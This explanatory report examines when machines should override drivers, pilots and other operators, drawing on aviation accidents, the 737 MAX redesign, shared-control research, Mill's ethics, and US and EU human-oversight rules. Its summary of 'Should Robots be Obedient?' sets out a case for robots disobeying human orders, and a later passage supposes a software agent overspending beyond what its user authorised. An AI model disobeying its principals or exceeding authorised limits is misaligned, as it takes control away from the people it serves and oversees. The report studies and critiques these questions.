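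Stopping drivers from changing lanes is harder to justify than braking for them. A car can easily detect whether someone is pressing the brake pedal, but to block a lane change it has to infer what the driver is about to do, for example from glances at the side mirror. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that one threshold can suit every driver, since they differ in skill and in how much risk they see in the same gap in traffic.

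### The rejected take-off

The threshold rule assumes that somebody has time to decide. Inagaki's main example is a decision for which there is almost none.

V1 is the highest speed at which an airliner's pilot can begin to abort a take-off and still stop on the runway. It depends on factors such as the aircraft's weight and the runway's length. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot should stop, but if it fails above V1, the pilot should take off on the remaining power and come back to land. *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, a case study for flight crews, gives one exception: a crew may still stop after V1 if it concludes that the aircraft is unsafe to fly.

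The rule for rejecting a take-off is simple but hard to apply. According to *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin closing the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms much like an engine failure. The case study cites an analysis of 74 rejected take-offs that ended with the aircraft running off the runway. In some of them, the crew had heard bangs or felt vibrations and wasn't sure that the aircraft could fly.

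A pilot who hesitates to abort a takeoff uses up runway quickly. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 77 metres a second. If the pilot hesitates for two seconds while the aircraft accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it will need about 260 metres more runway than if the pilot had braked at once.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision. In the model, the sensor can give a false alert, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and the loss from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. He then compared the expected loss after an alert when the pilot decides with the expected loss when the computer does. In the abstract of the original 2000 paper, he concluded that airlines should neither automate the decision fully nor always leave it to the pilot. The pilot should have authority far below V1, and the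 computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. At speeds in between, the answer depends on the situation.

This makes sense because a pilot far below V1 has plenty of runway left and risks little by taking another second to look. Close to V1, another second can turn a safe stop into an overrun. Inagaki calls the result a proof, but it depends on the model's assumptions. A computer that acts on engine failures would also need to handle fires, tyre failures and bird strikes, which might give the pilot a different reason to stop or go.

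Improving the display may be less drastic than letting the computer take over. The usual "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it under pressure. Inagaki calculated that the display would have to show "Go" or "Abort" instead for the pilot to keep authority throughout. But when he and two colleagues tested this in 1999, decisions were less accurate with the clearer display alone than when authority could pass to the computer.

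Airliners already intervene more mildly at this moment. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the computers delay the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to, say, 400 feet or about 25 seconds have passed since V1. The pilot still makes every decision, but without a loud bell that might prompt a disastrous attempt to stop.

Designers could also let the person choose when to hand over to the machine. William Rouse, who helped to develop the idea of shifting tasks between people and computers in the 1970s, saw that people need help most when they are too busy to ask for it. The experiments that Inagaki reviews give this some support. People who had to switch automation on themselves benefited less when their workload jumped unexpectedly, and tired people were less likely to switch it on at all. In another experiment, though, people managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they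 had the choice.

Inagaki also helped to simulate how operators and automation would deal with a leaking steam-generator tube in a nuclear power plant. On average, the work finished soonest when the automation acted unless the operator vetoed it (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), rather than when it asked for approval first. The operator's mental workload was lowest when the automation acted and then reported what it had done (level 7).

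### Should a machine obey an order or infer what the person wants?

A machine can sometimes detect a mistaken command because it conflicts with another from the same person. When the American Airlines crew near Cali tried to climb over the mountain, they applied full thrust but forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels on the wings that they had extended earlier to descend faster. Inagaki (2005) argues in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* that the aircraft should have retracted them automatically, overriding the earlier command to carry out the newer one, because hardly any pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

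*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a mathematical model. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or does something else. Each action has features, such as how long it takes and what it costs. An action's value to the person is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the person cares about it. The robot's goal is to maximize this value. The person knows the weights, but the robot has to estimate them from the person's orders.

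The person also makes mistakes, ordering action a with a probability proportional to

exp(V(a)/β)

where V(a) is the action's value and β measures how erratic the person is. As β approaches zero, the person nearly always orders the best action. As β grows, the orders become almost random.

Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the average value of what it does minus the average value of what the person ordered. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so a robot can do better only by sometimes disobeying. They prove that if a robot has a correct model and makes the best use of the orders so far, it never does worse on average than an obedient one. Such a robot should obey every order only if the person never makes a mistake. In their simulations, the robot's advantage was eventually larger when people were more erratic, but it took longer to appear because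 erratic orders are poor evidence of what someone wants.

A car that overrides unusual requests can correct a driver's slips, but it can also make mistakes when the driver's habits change. Suppose a driver wants the motorway on 99% of trips and the old road on 1%, and presses the wrong button 3% of the time. About 75% of requests for the old road will be slips, so a car that took the motorway anyway would usually be right. But if the driver changes jobs and now wants the old road on 10% of trips, only about 22% of those requests will be slips. A car that still relied on the old pattern would be wrong to override nearly four out of five requests for the old road.

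The robot in the paper can make a worse error when its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a car compares routes only by time and fuel, and the driver chooses one that is exactly halfway between two others on both. Whatever weights the car gives to time and fuel, one of the other routes will look at least as good, so the choice looks like a mistake, although the driver may like the view. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. The lane-keeping system at the start of this report had the same problem, because its model of the road included lane markings but not cyclists.

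Extra features did much less damage than missing ones. A robot that considered irrelevant features was more obedient than necessary, but it eventually gained its full advantage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend making the model too complex rather than too simple. They also tested a robot that obeyed the first ten orders while checking how many its model could explain. If the model could explain too few, the robot kept obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing, and equally well otherwise.

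"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concluded that machines should eventually choose when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. That seems sensible, particularly since its model makes the robot's task easier than it would be in practice. The simulated people made random errors, whereas real people make systematic ones that are harder to tell apart from preferences. The robot also shared the person's goals completely, while a company's software may partly serve the company. On the other hand, the robot could only obey or disobey, while a real machine with a few seconds to spare could ask the person first.

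### Blending two commands

When there is no time to ask the human, a machine can combine the human's command with its own instead of choosing one. In the blended steering that Wang and colleagues review, designers have to decide how much control the driver and the computer should each have. *Uncertainty-based Arbitration of Human-Machine Shared Control* (Owan, Garbini and Devasia, 2015) sets the machine's share at one minus the probability that the machine will fail.

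They tried this on a robot arm that had to put a peg into a hole. The robot had a stored position for the hole, which could be wrong, while a human operator could see the real hole through a camera. If the error in the stored position follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the machine's share of control at distance d from that position is

α = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. At two standard deviations away, the machine has 98% of the control. At one, it has 84%, and at the expected position of the hole it has 50%. The machine therefore handles most of the approach, and the person gains control where a wrong position would matter. The hand control also becomes stiffer when the machine is more certain, so the operator can feel how much to trust it.

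The blended system coped with position errors more than five times as large as the robot could handle alone. However, the experiment compared it only with the robot, so it can't show whether a person working without the robot would have done as well. Control also switched rapidly between the person and the robot when they disagreed near the hole, until Owan and colleagues smoothed the changes.

The formula for several independent kinds of failure appears to be mistaken, because it multiplies the failure probabilities together and subtracts the result from one. If two failures each had a 50% chance of happening, the machine would get 75% of the control, although the chance that neither happens is 25%.

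Most blended designs for cars assume that the automation is more reliable than the driver. *Human-Machine Adaptive Shared Control for Safe Automated Driving under Automation Degradation* (Huang, Lv and colleagues, 2021) presents one for times when it isn't, such as during sun glare or a positioning fault. The system predicts where the car will be in half a second if it follows the automation's commands. As that position gets closer to the edge of the safe area or to another vehicle, the system gives the automation less authority and the driver has to do more. This worked in the paper's tests, but it depends on an attentive driver, and people tend to stop watching automation that has worked well.

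Averaging can also produce a command that is worse than either original. If the driver steers left to avoid a tree and the computer steers right, an even blend will steer the car into the tree.

### Making the smallest safe change

A safety filter avoids this by starting from the person's command and changing it only as much as safety requires. It chooses the command u that

minimises (u − h)², subject to u being in S(x)

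Here h is the person's command, x is the current state of the vehicle, and S(x) is the set of commands that keep it safe. If h is in S(x), the filter changes nothing. If the driver steers left round the tree but not far enough, the filter steers a little further left.

The difficult part is working out S(x). One common method defines a safety margin b, such as the distance to an obstacle, and lets it shrink no faster than a fixed multiple of itself:

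db/dt ≥ −k·b

Suppose a remotely driven cart responds immediately to speed commands and is heading for a wall. The rule limits its speed to k times its distance from the wall. If k is 0.5 per second, the cart can travel at up to 10 metres per second when it is 20 metres away and 2 metres per second when it is 4 metres away. An operator who asks for 3 metres per second will notice no intervention until the cart is 6 metres away, when it begins to slow smoothly. A real car can't change speed instantly, so its filter also has to allow for braking distance.

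The A320's bank limit works similarly. If a pilot commands too steep a bank, the aircraft rolls only to the maximum angle its computers allow.

Small corrections can also lower the threshold for overriding. In the earlier braking example, the alarm had a 9.0% chance of being real, just below the 9.1% required to justify braking. If a gentler correction would prevent the same collision but do only 1 unit of harm when it wasn't needed, the threshold would fall to about 1%, and the same alarm would easily justify acting.

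However, the correction is small only if the machine's information is right. If the machine gets a false reading, as it did on Qantas 72, the smallest change that appears safe could be violent.

### The right to make a worse choice

Even a machine with perfect information might not be justified in overriding someone. If a driver knowingly takes a slower, rougher road because they like it, and nobody else is worse off, the choice is arguably theirs.

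The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that preventing harm to others is the only good reason to force people to act against their will. In one of his examples, which fits these machines well, someone is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn them. Mill thought a bystander could seize them and turn them back without really infringing their liberty, because they don't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge were only risky, the bystander should warn them and let them decide, unless they were a child or not in their right mind.

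By this standard, a car that stopped Philip Paxson before the missing bridge would have done what he wanted, while a car that prevented a willing driver from taking a rough road would go against the driver's wishes.

The threshold rule can include this objection as a further cost. Let A be the harm of overriding someone's deliberate choice, whether or not the machine is right about the danger. The threshold becomes

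q > (F + A)/(F + H)

If A is as large as H, the machine should never override, however certain the danger is. Some people would reject this approach because it lets a large enough H outweigh any choice. They see a right to choose as a limit on what the machine may do, not as another number to add up.

Few choices in traffic affect only the person who makes them. A speeding driver endangers passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, so Mill's principle gives speeding very little protection. The principle protects route choices much better, at least when the driver is alone and the road is open to traffic.

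Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to let it forbid what they want to do. In driving-simulator experiments they describe, where the computer never made a mistake, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake, but didn't fully accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car. Inagaki and Sheridan propose a soft limit instead. But the drivers' reluctance isn't a good argument for letting them go ahead in this case, since the people in the faster car would also get hurt.

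Getting permission in advance avoids part of the problem. Inagaki argues that a machine may take life-saving action without an order if the operator approved such actions beforehand. His argument is most convincing when the operator understood what they were approving and could have refused. That is rarely true of someone who buys a car and never reads the manual.

Prior approval can also conflict with what the person wants later. At Cali, the newer command was obviously the one to follow. But a driver who sets a speed limiter when calm, then stamps on the accelerator when late for work, may well regret the newer command.

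## How do design and law keep the operator in control?

A pilot can be right to override a machine and still fail because the correct switch is hard to find or the aircraft is already too far out of trim to fly. Designers can prevent many of these failures, and regulators require some of the safeguards by law.

### Seven measures and the failures they prevent

| Measure | Failure it guards against | A case that shows the need |
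|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | One false reading sets the machine off | Lion Air 610 |
| Limits on strength and repetition | Repeated commands add up until the person can't counter them | MCAS on both 737 MAX flights |
| A visible sign that the machine is acting | The person pushes against it without knowing what it is doing | China Airlines 140 at Nagoya |
| One known action that stops it | The person has to work out which part to switch off | Lufthansa 1829 |
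| A safe state after disengagement | The person gets back a vehicle that is already hard to control | Ethiopian 302 |
| Training in that action | The person knows the action but is slow or hesitant in using it | Weak responses to TCAS |
| A record of every override | The next crew meets the same fault unprepared | The Lion Air flight the night before the crash |

Two sensors help only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each is faulty on one flight in 10,000. If the faults were unrelated, both would be faulty on one flight in 100 million. But if 5% of each sensor's faults have a shared cause, such as ice, both will be faulty on about one flight in 200,000, 500 times as often. A third sensor of the same type would freeze in the same ice. The designer would gain more by estimating the angle of attack in another way, for example from the aircraft's speed, weight and load factor, and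 comparing the results.

The safe state depends on the vehicle. A driverless taxi can usually stop at the roadside. An airliner can't stop in the air, so the nearest equivalent is steady, trimmed flight with a pilot who knows that the automation is off.

A useful record of an override includes what the sensors measured, what the machine commanded, what the person did and what happened next. With enough of these records, a manufacturer can estimate how many of the machine's errors people correct and how many of its good decisions they spoil. But pilots may hide their overrides if they expect punishment. Partly for this reason, NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for US aviation, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

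### What US law requires

In US law, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and "the final authority" on it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from any operating rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires, and must explain the departure in writing if the FAA asks.

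This rule gives the pilot legal authority, but it doesn't require a manufacturer to build an aircraft that carries out every command. For example, a pilot may be legally entitled to bank an A320 to 80 degrees, but the aircraft will stop at 67.

The design rules are separate. eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the rule for autopilots on large aircraft, covers several of the measures in the table. Each pilot must be able to disengage the autopilot quickly from the control wheel or its equivalent, and the automatic thrust from the thrust levers. The system must show which mode it is in. The position of the selector switch doesn't count, presumably because the switch shows which mode somebody selected, not what the system is doing. When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a warning they can see and hear, distinct from every other cockpit warning.

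The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014) explains how a manufacturer can comply. Pilots should be able to find the autopilot's disengagement button without looking and press it without changing their grip. A manufacturer may provide a second way to disengage the autopilot, but the FAA doesn't accept a circuit breaker as the second way.

Pilots don't always disconnect the autopilot before taking the controls. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reported that airlines taught crews that only one pilot, human or automatic, should fly at a time. Yet in every case that the researchers and the NTSB had studied, pilots had grabbed the controls with the autopilot still engaged. In one case, the aircraft pitched violently, reaching 2.3 g, and four people in the cabin were injured. Under the revised rule, the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies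 an override force. The change was sensible, because frightened pilots will probably keep grabbing the controls despite their training.

Under the FAA's guidance, the autopilot should disengage when the pilot pushes hard enough to show an intent to overpower it, but not when somebody bumps the column while climbing into a seat. On some aircraft, 25 pounds of force (about 111 newtons) has been enough outside the approach. That is more than twice the most force a driver may need to override lane keeping. A high threshold prevents nuisance disengagements, but it also lets a pilot push quite hard while the autopilot stays on. The guidance therefore says that the automatic trim shouldn't run against the pilot during such a push in a way that would upset the aircraft later. At Nagoya, the trim ran against the pilot in this way until the stabiliser was near its limit.

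The rule also limits the disturbance when the autopilot disengages. In normal conditions, disengagement may cause no more than a slight increase in the crew's workload or some discomfort in the cabin. In rare conditions it may cause a larger disturbance, possibly with non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength. If the autopilot is holding an aircraft that is badly out of trim, the guidance recommends an alert ("bark before bite") before the autopilot disengages.

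For large helicopters, eCFR's *§ 29.1329 Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* requires that one pilot be able to overpower the automatic pilot.

These rules leave two gaps. First, they require a button that disconnects the autopilot, but envelope protection and MCAS work even when the pilot is flying by hand, and the button stops neither. Second, the rule for large aircraft assumes that the pilot begins to correct a malfunction "within a reasonable period of time". A manufacturer that assumes too fast a response can therefore satisfy the rule with a system that real crews can't handle, much as Boeing did when it assumed pilots would respond within three seconds.

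### What regulators changed after the 737 MAX

After the Lion Air crash in 2018, the FAA only ordered airlines to add a procedure to the pilots' manual. After another crash, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) replaced that order with one requiring changes to the aircraft itself.

The directive required Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which compares two sensors and limits the strength and repetition of the system's commands. Aviation Today (2020) quotes the FAA as saying that using the electric trim switches no longer resets MCAS, as it did in the original design when pilots made corrections. Each flight-control computer now also checks itself and the other one, which stops erroneous trim commands.

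The FAA also required a working alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors. On the earlier MAX, a software error had kept this alert from working unless the airline had bought an optional display, which most airlines hadn't.

Some commenters on the proposal, including families of those who died on Ethiopian 302, questioned whether the aircraft should have MCAS at all, or wanted it to keep working after a failure. The FAA answered that a function must survive a single failure only if the aircraft needs it to fly and land safely. An airliner that loses an engine can land on the other one. Similarly, a MAX pilot can still lower the nose without MCAS by moving the column forward, although the column won't get heavier in the way the certification rules require. The redesigned MCAS therefore shuts down after most failures and turns on a warning light.

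This is a good argument for letting MCAS switch itself off, and it applies to many other automatic functions. But it holds only if the system can detect its own failure and people can do without the function. The crew of a missile battery under attack cannot do without it.

The FAA also tested the procedures in simulator trials with the regulators of Brazil, Canada and the EU, using airline pilots of varying experience. It concluded that MAX crews needed special training in a full flight simulator. Before the crashes, pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short course on a computer. The trials also identified three possible improvements to the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which mattered because the crews in the crashes had faced confusing airspeed readings.

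When EASA approved the aircraft's return to service in January 2021, it let crews pull a circuit breaker to silence a stick shaker that was going off falsely. The FAA did not include this step. EASA wanted to remove a distraction, but a crew that silenced the wrong warning would lose its protection against a real stall.

In December 2020, the US Congress responded to Boeing's silence about MCAS by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, and how that system can fail.

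### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system, with a button or something similar, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state". The design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

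The Act requires all of these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". It is more specific about some systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt police and border work where this would be disproportionate. As with two sensors, one person can catch the other's error, but both may well make the same mistake if they see the same misleading photograph.

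None of this applies yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the duties for specified uses in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and policing will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into regulated products, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives a new start date of 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

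Even then, Article 14 will apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly. Under the aviation clause on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" in the EU's own aviation rules, and the European Commission's *Article 109* uses the same wording for road vehicles. The Act's main effect on flying will come through EASA. The Act doesn't cover military systems, and an ordinary navigation app probably isn't high-risk. Its human oversight rules will therefore directly govern very few of the machines that override drivers, pilots and gunners.

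It will also be difficult to check whether anyone complies. An inspector can see whether a machine has a stop button, but it is much harder to tell whether the operator remains aware of automation bias, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) counts among the key requirements. The obvious test is to plant errors in the output and count how many the operators catch, but this takes time and money. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complained that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. The experiments with busy participants and reliable machines suggest the complaint is fair.

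### When the system has learned from data

Engineers could write out the rules that MCAS followed, and investigators could find the ones that went wrong. The behaviour of a system that has learned from data comes from a large set of numbers that a training program adjusted to fit examples, and nobody can trace each number to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* identifies this as the main difficulty, because the usual methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of the design.

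Testing can't easily make up for the missing explanation. If failures occur at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, a manufacturer needs

e^(−rT) ≤ 0.05, or T ≥ 3/r

Testing a learned system against the airliner target of one catastrophe in a billion hours would take three billion hours of flying without one, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Conventional software can't pass such a test either, so its makers rely on arguments about how they designed it. Makers of learned systems have fewer such arguments.

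The calculation also shows why the FAA distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed once in service, from learning AI, which keeps changing. Each change makes the hours already flown weaker evidence of safety. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its "original safety profile". Pilots also can't train for a system that may behave differently next month.

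The FAA proposes to begin with low-risk uses and to keep its existing rules wherever they work. It has some experience to build on from ACAS X, the newest collision avoidance standards, which replace TCAS's hand-designed logic with risk models developed through machine learning. The pilot's role needn't change much, because the system still gives the same kind of instructions, such as to climb.

Under the roadmap, designers should also treat AI as a tool and never as a copilot. The reasons are partly about responsibility and partly practical. A pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to fail as a person would, by getting tired or hesitating, but it is more likely to fail abruptly and with no sign of uncertainty. Designers must also state which tasks belong to the person and which to the system, as Directive 3000.09 requires for the controls of American weapons.

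EASA (2026) sorts aviation AI into four levels, from software that only processes information (level 0) to systems that operate with little or no human intervention (level 3). At level 2, the system makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight. This level could include both a system that waits for approval and one that acts unless somebody objects, and operators need to know which they have.

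The agency says oversight requires more than placing a human "in the loop", and that the person needs a workable role, with training, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover. Regulators should ask whether that role is realistic when things go wrong as well as on a normal day. Answering that question honestly for MCAS might have exposed the flawed assumption that pilots would respond within three seconds.

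Much of this is still at the proposal stage. EASA published draft specifications in November 2025, and Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to each branch of aviation. In June 2026 the agency released wider draft guidance, which it says extends to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Aviation professionals seem cautious. In an EASA survey, they rated their acceptance of AI at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one of eight imagined uses. They also worried that people would lose their skills, which would be a problem for any design that relies on a pilot to take over.

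### "Authorize"

Merlin Labs, an American start-up, is testing a system that requests the pilot's approval before it acts. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a 2026 flight over Rhode Island in a small Cessna Caravan. The Merlin Pilot system used a language model to interpret spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller and answered over the radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot, Matt Diamond, kept his hands off the controls. When he said "Authorize", the aircraft began to turn to its new course. The system later flew the approach and landed in a slight crosswind.

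This is action by consent. It suits the task because the most likely error is a misheard instruction, such as a heading of 210 degrees instead of 240, and a pilot who heard the controller can catch that before the aircraft turns. But a pilot who correctly says "Authorize" forty times on a flight may stop comparing the two headings, as Billings feared of pilots who press "yes" too often. Merlin could measure the problem by inserting wrong headings into simulated flights.

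Merlin's chief executive, Matthew George, told CNN that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show that software would prevent most of them, because it leaves out the accidents that pilots prevent, as the Lufthansa crew did when it recovered from two frozen sensors.

The Air Line Pilots Association, a union for over 79,000 American and Canadian pilots, objects to replacing pilots with automation in general. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, told CNN that technology can improve safety but will never be a substitute for two trained and rested pilots on the flight deck. The union has an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, but it also has a point, since a second pilot can notice that the first has approved a wrong turn. Merlin says passenger flights without pilots are far off and that it wants AI to work alongside human pilots. It has made hundreds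 of test flights but doesn't yet have FAA certification. The US Air Force may be the first to use its system, in C-130 cargo planes.

Diamond approved one turn at a time, but people who use software agents (programs that carry out long tasks on a computer) often approve a whole task and see few of the steps. An agent may therefore go beyond what its user authorised before the user notices. Suppose somebody asks an agent to book a hotel room for less than £150. The agent may break that limit if it exists only in the instruction, but it can't overspend on a card if the bank declines any payment above £150, even when nobody is watching. A stop button helps much less, because an agent can finish a purchase before its user has read that it started.

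### Who takes the blame?

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a machine and its operator fail together, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the system. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the operator takes the blame, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

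One of Elish's cases is Air France 447. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, now flying by hand without stall protection, stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

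The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car fits her argument even better. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had done too little to counter people's known tendency to stop watching automation, and that the car's own emergency braking was off while Uber's computer drove. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

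Companies are sometimes penalized, but Boeing was penalized only after two crashes had killed 346 people. In 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

A reasonable reply to Elish is that people pay more attention when they know they will have to answer for the outcome. If responsibility is spread among a manufacturer, a software supplier and an airline, each may assume that another is checking. Some experiments support this reply. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had found that students often followed a faulty computer, and in 2000 they reported that students did so less when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In an earlier study of 25 airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, though those who already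 felt responsible checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

Naming a responsible person probably helps when that person has something to check and time to check it. It would not have helped on Qantas Flight 72, where the captain pulled back on his sidestick at once but the aircraft did not respond for nearly two seconds.

In its roadmap, the FAA accepts that responsibility shifts from the operator to the designer as automation takes over tasks, and says that the AI itself can't be accountable. The pilot-in-command rule still makes the pilot directly responsible for the flight. These two positions are easy enough to reconcile when it is clear who was doing what, but harder in the seconds after a machine hands over control.

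In those cases, it could help to ask, as safety investigators do, whether another person with the same training and information would probably have done the same thing. If most would have, punishing the one who happened to be there won't prevent the next accident. Investigators can estimate the proportion from simulator trials and records of past overrides. If nine crews in ten fail to stop a false activation in the time available, the manufacturer should be held responsible for a crew's failure to stop it as well as for the design.
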